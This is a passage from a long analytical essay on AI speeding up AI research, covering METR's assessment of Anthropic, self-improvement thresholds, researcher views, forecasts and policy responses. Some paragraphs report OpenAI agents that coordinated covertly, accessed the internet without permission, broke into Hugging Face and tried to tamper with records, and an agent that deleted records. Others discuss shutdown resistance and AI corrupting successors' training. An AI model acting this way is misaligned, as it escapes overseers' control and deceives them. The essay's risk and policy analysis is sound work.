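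The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A doubled rate means the models gained about as much in the last year as they previously would have in two.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
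|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Same method with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower result across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the comparison would understate how good they are. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, and the second would support it.

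A lasting acceleration inside a company can be hard to see in its public models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only public models, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9× and made a single jump much less plausible.

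#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, which counts against Todd's earlier suspicion. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in a doubled pace, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.7. In Todd's estimate, making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes progress 1.2 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, AI would have to make researchers about 3.7 times as productive to multiply the pace by 1.7.

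That is close to the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported in March, and far above Greenblatt's estimate. The models had improved by October, so Greenblatt could have been right about the spring. But Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so METR's result surprised even people who had studied the question closely. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within a few months, or extra research labour matters more than these forecasters assumed, or the index overstates the acceleration.

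#### What did Anthropic keep secret?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

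Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, it matters more for forecasts than the exact size of the current speed-up. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment here much more than they do for some other conclusions.

METR also had access to the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought the true number was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97× from one of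 the leading indicators in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up.

The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from current models.

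METR's assessment is the best available evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. But it covers only one company and mostly tasks with clear goals and answers, so broad capabilities may be improving more slowly.

### Does each better model add enough to keep the loop going?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without further growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. AI companies were adding both staff and chips throughout 2026, so a doubled pace of research doesn't show that their acceleration is self-sustaining.

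Their test is how much one extra ECI point adds to research productivity. A point is a small improvement, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. In past data, a tenfold increase in training compute raised a model's score by about 15 points. They calculate the threshold in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r, the returns to research effort, is about 1.
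2. One ECI point corresponds to about 15% more training compute. If better algorithms work like extra compute, a 15% gain in efficiency also adds one point.
3. With r at 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency, or progress slows down. Each extra point therefore has to add at least 15% to research effort.

One estimate of how much each point has added so far starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold increase (1.15^16 ≈ 9.4).

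Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is probably too high, because it relies on the staff survey and because labour is only part of research effort. The calculation is also slightly mismatched, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Using Greenblatt's 1.6-fold gain, each point would have added only 3%.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, though. The first few points probably added little, because early coding tools needed a lot of supervision. If productivity later doubled over five points, each of those points added about 15%, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues also think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

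#### How secure is the 15% threshold?

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain, because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency, an estimate from 2024. Other estimates of that growth range from 1.5-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs, to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. Putting those numbers into the same formula, with research effort still tripling every year, moves the threshold a long way:

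| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research effort each ECI point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | about 42% |
| 3× | 1 | about 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | about 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself, but if it grows only 1.5-fold, the loop is far from that threshold. The calculation therefore can't establish whether the threshold has been crossed, though it hasn't been on the inputs that Cunningham and colleagues consider most reasonable.

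The formula may also understate the threshold, because many past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs. If the stock of chips stopped growing, a 15% gain in measured efficiency might add less than one point.

#### What would companies need to publish?

Most of this uncertainty comes from missing data. AI companies have published little about the training compute of models released since 2024, or about how they divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share spent on running AI researchers.

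That share would allow another estimate of the gain per point, without asking staff how productive they feel. Older research on the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as having 15–30% more AI researchers at the previous quality. If running AI researchers took up a tenth of the research budget, one point would add only about 1.5–3% to total research effort. Even if a point were worth 30% more researchers, running them would have to take up at least half the budget to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this trade-off comes from old studies of different tasks, so it may not describe current models.

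Better evidence on productivity would come from randomised trials in which some teams use a new model and others keep the previous one. Companies could also report what share of their technical advances AI produced, which would be more informative than the share of code it wrote. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, as METR's redactions show, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies could make much of it public.

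## What do researchers expect, and what do they want done?

Estimates of r and measurements of AI's contribution leave a lot to judgement, and researchers interpret them very differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

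Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion loosely, as exponential growth in which each AI system builds a better successor faster than the last and eventually needs no human help, so someone could accept the idea without expecting years of progress in a few months.

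The sample probably favours people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found through personal contacts and through papers and workshops on topics such as self-improving AI, and only 14% took part. One PhD student told them that most AI researchers don't even think about the problem. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to opinion across the field, and the interviews are more useful for explaining why researchers disagree.

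### Why company staff and academics disagree

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Much of this depends on tasks that are hard to automate. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected AI to struggle more with ideas. One PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, which makes such ideas very hard to evaluate. Two participants thought AI could easily produce ideas but would have trouble rejecting the bad ones. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

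Each group had explanations for the other's views. A former researcher at one of the companies had seen earlier objections proved wrong as the models improved. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that companies want to impress investors, and participants at the companies admitted that believers are more likely to join them. These biases are all plausible, but company staff also see unreleased models and internal data, so their confidence partly reflects information that outsiders don't have.

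Some participants named results that would change their minds. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of AI-written code with no mistakes. AI has since translated a 500,000-line program into another language, so it has probably passed that milestone. A PhD student asked for something harder, a new approach to post-training that AI both proposes and verifies on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Epoch AI ran a similar test in which models tried to invent a training method, and no model's method fully matched the human one.

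### How soon do people expect it?

Several forecasts from November 2026 come from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guests. Patel gave his own in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his as a private citizen in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

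| Who | When | Forecast or aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | One-in-three chance, if nothing slows progress, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year |
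| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | More than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | About 20% chance of the same thing, with a median date of 2040 for full automation |

OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. The company set it in October 2025, along with a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and has since announced that it met the intern goal. Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extrapolation. They calculate that if METR's measure of task length keeps doubling about every three months, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take a person several months.

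That extrapolation depends heavily on the doubling time. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the rate Anthropic reports, it would reach about eight months of full-time work by June 2028, or about three years if it doubles every three months. Either would be enough for many research projects, but METR's measure only requires success half the time, and it doesn't capture how much judgement is needed to choose a project.

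### Does success in mathematics carry over to AI research?

Patel had been more sceptical. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he observed that companies were training models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if AI that learned like a person were close. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

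AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of why Patel changed his mind. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. By late 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, where problems are solved through extreme persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He gives the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, believes people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

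Patel quotes an objection from Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new theory can be worth more to them than a long list of solved problems, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a training recipe works.

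This is a good point about goals, but checking a new training recipe can take far more computing power than checking a formal proof. Epoch AI's test also gave models the kind of problem that Patel expects them to do well on, and the two models that hadn't seen the answer did badly. Models haven't yet improved as quickly on these problems as they did in mathematics, though they may.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses another problem, raised by a reader, Cindy Wu, which is that somebody has to define a score before it can be improved. She thinks that turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel suggests several measures that don't depend on any particular design. Developers could measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether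 a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. It would be hard for a model to do well on these by memorising answers. But none of them measures whether an AI system would make a good nurse or manager, so Patel's forecast for every field also depends on progress in narrow areas spreading to others.

Like Davidson, he expects it to spread because learning algorithms often work well on new tasks. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. He also points out that GPT-6, which can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't edit his videos, is better than GPT-3 at almost everything. He imagines automated research making the progress between those two models, about six years' worth, in a single year. That is possible in Davidson and Houlden's simulation but may be less likely than not.

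### Would automated research be enough?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software-driven explosion. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of training data to disappear quickly as research speeds up.

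Erdil doubts that the loop would last long enough on a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give high odds to something like ten years of progress in six months. In the terms used earlier, he is unsure that r would stay above 1 without more compute, and existing estimates justify his doubt. Erdil could be right even if OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, because the initial burst of progress might fade.

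Both accept that their probabilities don't differ hugely, and that even the lower one calls for a serious plan. Erdil's views have changed since 2025, when he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades.

### Why would a fast takeoff be dangerous?

Most of the dangers people associate with a fast takeoff would also exist if progress were slow. Eighteen of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study thought automated AI research would make all other AI risks worse, and 17 worried that progress would become too fast for people to understand or control. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after as much progress as would previously have taken 20 years.

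Speed is especially dangerous where AI helps the attacker more than the defender. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it person by person. They are less worried about cyberattacks, because attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. But software defence also has slow steps. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and Anthropic reports that fixing them became the bottleneck.

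Automated research could also weaken human oversight. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A company racing its competitors would then have a strong reason to check less of the code. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies would try "by all means" to remove people from the process once they slowed it down. Having fewer people involved would leave fewer chances to notice a problem and fewer experts able to fix it. An AI system with the wrong goals could then pass them on to its successors by corrupting their training.

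There is no real case of that last step, but AI agents have escaped their limits. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work separately on hacking tests. They began coordinating through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Those agents weren't designing new models, but a company that can't keep agents inside a test would have trouble trusting them with its research.

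The third danger is to checks on power. Courts, rival companies and other countries can't restrain a group that can vastly outthink them all. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Automating government work could also make it easier to seize power, because fewer officials would have to cooperate. In the interviews, one former company researcher feared that whoever automated AI research first would gain permanent control over the future of AI.

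### Would the rest of the world slow it down?

Many of these effects depend on more than a clever AI system. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulations. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it does at everything else, which would give people more time to prepare. In Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which involved much more than extra horsepower, since farming, transport, law and finance also changed and people moved into cities.

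The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would change in a year. It is less reassuring about oversight and power, because a company could lose control of its research without building a factory. Christiano thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. Slow physical work can also make some threats worse, as the vaccine example shows.

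A fast takeoff might bring medical cures, or factories that assemble products atom by atom, years or decades earlier than current progress would. Getting a treatment five years sooner could save someone with a fatal disease, so slowing AI down has a real downside. But if delays in the physical world hold back the harms, they should also hold back many of the cures. A drug designed in an afternoon, for example, would still need trials in patients. Faster AI could also help reduce the risks by speeding up safety research and strengthening defences.

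### What do they want done?

Chan and colleagues want governments to see what is happening inside AI companies, prepare ways to slow or direct an intelligence explosion, and help society adapt. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some support comes from people at the companies that would have to follow any resulting rules.

Visibility matters because the most capable systems may never go on sale. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies to keep such systems increasingly for internal use, but in their results they count only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make renting that compute to customers a waste. But others said companies need revenue to satisfy their investors.

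Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report standard figures to governments and independent auditors. These would cover the data now missing on AI's share of the research, the pace of progress and company budgets, as well as incidents involving internal systems. Governments could also place inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Reporting is the easiest of their proposals to defend, since the data would help test every forecast in the table. METR's redacted assessment shows how much outsiders miss when a company chooses what to publish.

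Slowing an explosion is more contentious. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allow further development only if safety measures are adequate, or limit how fast capabilities rise. They also want ways to pause particular research in data centres, and tools for checking that companies and countries keep to any agreement. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

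Limits of this kind also need a reliable measure. Field and colleagues found researchers split over "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response when AI crosses them. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. A rule against AI that improves itself, for instance, might cover an ordinary compiler. Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, either instead of red lines or alongside them.

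To help society adapt, Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control over AI, medical defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools for the people who keep governments in check. They also want countries to share incident reports and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. Much of this would be useful even if AI progress never accelerated.

*AI is learning to build itself* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed an international mechanism through which the major developers could together slow down or temporarily stop work on the most advanced models if the risks became too hard to control. Anthropic didn't call for an immediate halt, and it considers a pause by one company ineffective. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the trigger for a pause as models starting to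 build their own successors. If that means full automation, the pause might come too late, because research could already be moving very fast while people still did a small part of it.

Christiano wants companies to act sooner, by pausing improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if its models were going wrong. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that if a global treaty will be needed, the United States should stop antagonising China.

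All of these plans are hard to time. One interview participant pointed out that a limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Chan and colleagues propose building the tools now, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking, but using them only as evidence of danger appears.

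## Does the forecast rest on assumptions about mind and reality?

People who forecast an intelligence explosion mostly argue about chips, data and the returns to research, and seldom discuss what minds are. Some critics think these forecasters assume a view of what reality is fundamentally made of. The view critics usually name is physicalism, which holds that everything, including the mind, is physical. If the forecast depends on physicalism, anyone who doubts physicalism has a reason to doubt the forecast, however good its measurements are.

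The magazine Phi/AI makes this case in an essay, *How metaphysical beliefs shape critical aspects of AI development*. The essay criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Phi/AI interprets them as expecting RSI to cause an intelligence explosion, and the resulting systems to pursue goals that don't include human survival. The essay calls this a sensible prediction for a physicalist, who supposedly sees the universe as a "lifeless sandbox" and intelligence as mere optimisation.

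The essay's general argument is that intelligence goes along with consciousness, and that science can't observe consciousness directly. It concludes that beliefs about consciousness are metaphysical, and that every prediction about intelligence therefore depends on metaphysics. The last step doesn't follow. Doctors can predict that an anaesthetic will make a patient unconscious without a theory of consciousness, and people can likewise predict what a machine will do without knowing whether it feels anything.

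One can accept the forecast without being a physicalist. Chalmers, for example, is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, on which consciousness isn't physical, and still defends the argument for an intelligence explosion. However, some more specific claims about minds and reality would affect the forecast if true, such as that designing machines requires consciousness, that no computer can do what a human mind does, or that a higher power would step in. These claims need separate treatment because each could be true without the others.

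### Does design require consciousness?

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield holds that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom", according to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to a collection of replies to Chalmers. If AI research needs that kind of understanding, and machines can't be conscious, the improvement loop would stall at the work that requires such understanding.

Existing systems make this hard to believe for at least some design work. AlphaEvolve found a better way to run part of Gemini's training. If AlphaEvolve isn't conscious, that work didn't require consciousness. If it is conscious, then computers can be conscious, and the requirement doesn't rule them out. A defender of Greenfield's view could still say that consciousness is necessary for judgement, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, and models remain weaker than people at this. But their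 judgement has been improving too, and if they eventually match the best researchers, the same argument will apply.

Chalmers avoids the question of whether machines have conscious experiences by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces. His conclusion is also only about behaviour, so he is not simply winning the argument by definition. A training method that halves the compute a model needs does so whether or not its inventor had conscious experiences. A machine without them could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one.

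### Could a computer do everything a mind does?

One of Chalmers's arguments for the possibility of human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be an AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected the first step in 1961, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He argued that, for any consistent formal system, a human can see the truth of a statement that the system can't prove, so the human mind must be more than any such system.

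But a person can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, which is often very hard to establish. Without that knowledge, a person can conclude only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, which a machine can also work out. Even if Lucas were right, his argument would show only that each machine misses some statements that a human can recognise as true. Such a machine could still design better neural networks than any human.

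The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought relies on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism, so engineers could in principle build machines that use the same processes. That reply defends the possibility of AI but not of a software-driven explosion, which has to happen on existing chips. If Penrose is right and AI research depends on such processes, better algorithms would eventually stop helping until someone built a new kind of hardware. AI already completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, so the part that no algorithm can do would have to be in the remaining three quarters or so.

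John Searle's 1980 objection is about whether machines understand, and it doesn't limit what they can do. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese. The person could give perfect answers without understanding them, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. If the questions were about chip design, engineers could still use the answers to build better chips.

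#### The abstraction barrier

Lerchner (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, arguing that computation is a way of describing a physical process rather than a physical process in its own right. For example, a voltage in a chip would count as a 0 or a 1 only because someone had divided the range of voltages into symbols, and Lerchner thinks this takes a being that has experiences. On this view, AI can simulate consciousness but never have it. That alone wouldn't affect whether AI could improve AI.

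Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, describe a related hypothesis that would count against the forecast. AI systems learn concepts such as force and causality from human writing. Under the hypothesis, which they call the abstraction barrier, these systems may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to the physical world. They think it very unlikely that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. In their view, AI's achievements so far, including new theorems and protein structures, mostly explore or combine existing ideas.

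If the barrier exists, a single AI system might never get far beyond human level, and growth might slow to the pace of physical experiments. Large groups of systems could still get far beyond human level. If Patel is right that people could have invented the transformer earlier from existing ideas, much AI research may not need fundamentally new concepts.

The hypothesis also combines the claim that a system may need contact with the world through sensors and experiments with the claim that it may need to experience that contact. Developers can give sensors and experiments to a machine that has no experiences. Models trained mostly on text could fail because they lack either the contact or the experience, so their failures are weak evidence that consciousness is necessary.

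#### A nonphysical mind

The most direct challenge to the forecast is a strong form of dualism, associated with Descartes, in which a nonphysical mind affects what the brain does. If no artificial system could do what that mind does, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't think the question is entirely settled.

Even if this view is correct, recursive self-improvement might still be possible. Chalmers notes that it could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, as long as the system was good enough at designing its successors. To rule out an intelligence explosion, a dualist would have to show that AI research in particular requires a nonphysical mind, which is less plausible now that AI does a growing share of that research.

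### Would a higher power step in?

Phi/AI proposes a procedure called "metaphysical variation analysis" for important decisions:

1. Choose the three to five most plausible views of reality.
2. Adopt the best one as a default, and note its weak points.
3. Work out how the expected result would change under each of the others.
4. Look for patterns, such as four views out of five agreeing, and adjust the original estimate.

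The essay applies this to the risk of extinction from AI, using three alternatives to physicalism. In a Christian universe, God might perform miracles to save humanity. If people live in a simulation, its operators might intervene. In a version of cosmopsychism, the universe has a single collective consciousness that can steer quantum events to keep life in balance. Since extinction seems less likely in all three cases, Phi/AI concludes that people should lower their estimate of the risk, though it describes the three views as examples to take with a grain of salt.

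Averaging a forecast over several views of reality is reasonable, but the result depends on the probabilities used. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if no higher power intervenes. If there is a 20% chance that a higher power exists, and a 50% chance that it would prevent the extinction, the risk falls only to 45% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%). The essay offers no evidence for any particular value of either probability. It cites a survey figure of 52% for expert philosophers who accept or lean towards physicalism, but the other 48% don't all expect a higher power to prevent extinction, and Chalmers, for example, gives no sign of expecting it.

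The answer also depends on which alternatives are considered. All three include a protector, but a god might intend the world to end, and the operators of a simulation might switch it off. The essay compares humanity under cosmopsychism to the cells of a body, which higher processes keep in balance, but a healthy body does this partly by killing billions of its own cells every day. Adding views like these could raise the estimated risk, so counting how many views agree is a poor substitute for asking how likely each one is.

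History is little help either, because a power that prevents only human extinction could have allowed every plague and war so far. Phi/AI suggests looking for such protection experimentally, and cites the discovery of quantum non-locality as a precedent. It mistakenly describes non-locality as the ability to share or transmit information instantly over any distance, but the correlations between distant particles can't carry a message. Experimental evidence of a protector would be a good reason to revise the forecast, but nobody has found any.

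A god could prevent extinction without preventing an intelligence explosion, by letting AI become superintelligent and then protecting people from it. A higher power would be one of Chalmers's defeaters only if it stopped the improvement. Living in a simulation wouldn't by itself stop AI from improving, because a better algorithm would still work inside one. Awret reports that the philosopher Barry Dainton thinks the chance that people already live in a simulation may be much higher than it seems.

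The forecast could also depend on whether evolution had supernatural help. Chalmers argued in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. That argument fails if evolution needed supernatural help. But developers now have direct evidence of what machines can do, so the forecast depends less on the argument than it did then.

### Would a successor think of itself as a self?

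Some forecasts assume that later AI systems will want to keep improving. Shanahan (2012) questions this in *Satori Before Singularity* by asking what a mind better than a human one would be like. Humans think of themselves as selves, firmly separated from the world outside, and worry about their survival. Shanahan attributes this to evolution, which shaped the brain to keep one body and its offspring alive. An artificial mind wouldn't need to think of itself this way.

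To make this easier to imagine, Shanahan adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher John Campbell, in which intelligent creatures regularly split in two and merge, passing on their memories each time. Between these events, they have enough time to complete a train of thought. They could do science together, but "I" would refer only to a short-lived individual, and personal survival would mean little. Instead of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", they might conclude only that "there is thought". Such a life would be easier for software, because a computer can copy and combine memories.

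Shanahan suggests that a mind that no longer held the human idea of the self might not want to reproduce or modify itself. If this were the only kind of mind beyond the human level, there would be AI+ but no AI++, and the explosion would stop. But Shanahan acknowledges that a system could become far more intelligent before it reached this state, and doesn't offer the scenario as a prediction.

Another problem with using Shanahan's argument to forecast today's AI is that companies decide to build the next model, and can do so whether or not the current one wants a successor. A system also doesn't need a human sense of self to resist interference. Genewein and colleagues explain that an agent may resist shutdown simply because it couldn't complete its goal afterwards. Shanahan's argument is a good warning against assuming that AI will have human motives, but it gives little reason to expect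 the self-improvement loop to stop.

### What does "self" mean if the code keeps changing?

Forecasts of growth don't depend on whether an AI remains the same system as it improves itself. If each generation replaced 90% of the system's code, only 0.1% of the original would remain after three generations. Whether it would still be the same system resembles the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. Jones's equation gives the same result whether or not the new AI researchers are the same individuals as the old ones.

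This is why Genewein and colleagues can treat "self" as a purely structural word, and they suggest "recursive auto-improvement" as an equally good name. Yampolskiy considered reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the philosophical problem. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) requires only that a self-improving system's outputs influence its later learning.

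Identity matters when people want what is true of one version of an AI system to stay true of the next. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, observes that claims about an AI system keeping its values or deceiving its makers assume that something persists. People track the identity of ordinary software from outside, with version records and controlled releases. But a system that could rewrite its own tests and its description of itself might change the features people would use to recognise it.

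Perrier analyses this with the algebra of operations, asking whether their order matters. In a simplified example, two numbers represent a system's goal and skill, starting at (1, 3). An update changes the system, and a check keeps the goal but sets the skill to zero.

| Update | Goal if the check comes after the update | Goal if the check comes before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Double the skill | 1 | 1 |
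| Double the skill and add the old skill to the goal | 4 | 1 |
| Double the skill and reverse the sign of the goal | −1 | −1 |

When the update only doubles the skill, the order makes no difference, and in Perrier's terms the update preserves the part that identifies the system. When the update mixes some of the skill into the goal, the order matters, and that part is no longer separate from the rest. But an update that turns the goal into its opposite also passes the test, so a system could remain the same by this standard and still become dangerous.

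The reverse is possible too, since two systems with no code in common could have the same goal. For safety, people need to know whether the goals have survived, and they can investigate that without deciding whether it is still the same system. They have to rely mainly on tests because of the Löbian obstacle and the difficulty of reading goals from a network's parameters. They also have to keep those tests out of the system's reach, since one Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed records that it could access.

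The same caution applies to safety assessments. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, but that assessment doesn't automatically extend to successors those models help build. If a successor keeps the model's name but has different goals, the old assessment is out of date.

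## Should metaphysical questions be settled before such growth begins?

An intelligence explosion could happen whichever view of mind and reality is right, but people would still have to decide what to do with it. Some of those decisions depend on questions that philosophers haven't settled, such as which machines can suffer. One argument gives these questions a deadline:

1. Takeoff may take only months or a few years.
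2. Some choices that people or AI systems make during that time may become practically impossible to reverse, which researchers call lock-in.
3. Making those choices well depends on unsettled philosophical questions.
4. Philosophers usually need far longer than a few years to settle such questions.
5. So people should settle them before the takeoff begins.

All four premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people could instead slow the takeoff, avoid permanent choices, or leave the questions to something better at philosophy. Most of the debate is about whether these alternatives would work.

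AI could make lock-in possible, even though no human institution has lasted forever. Regimes end partly because rulers die, officials disobey and children reject their parents' views. Software doesn't age, and developers can copy it exactly, so an AI system could keep the same goal for as long as it held power. People could also use AI to make their own values permanent, since a government that had automated its work would need fewer people to cooperate.

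### Where the deadline argument came from

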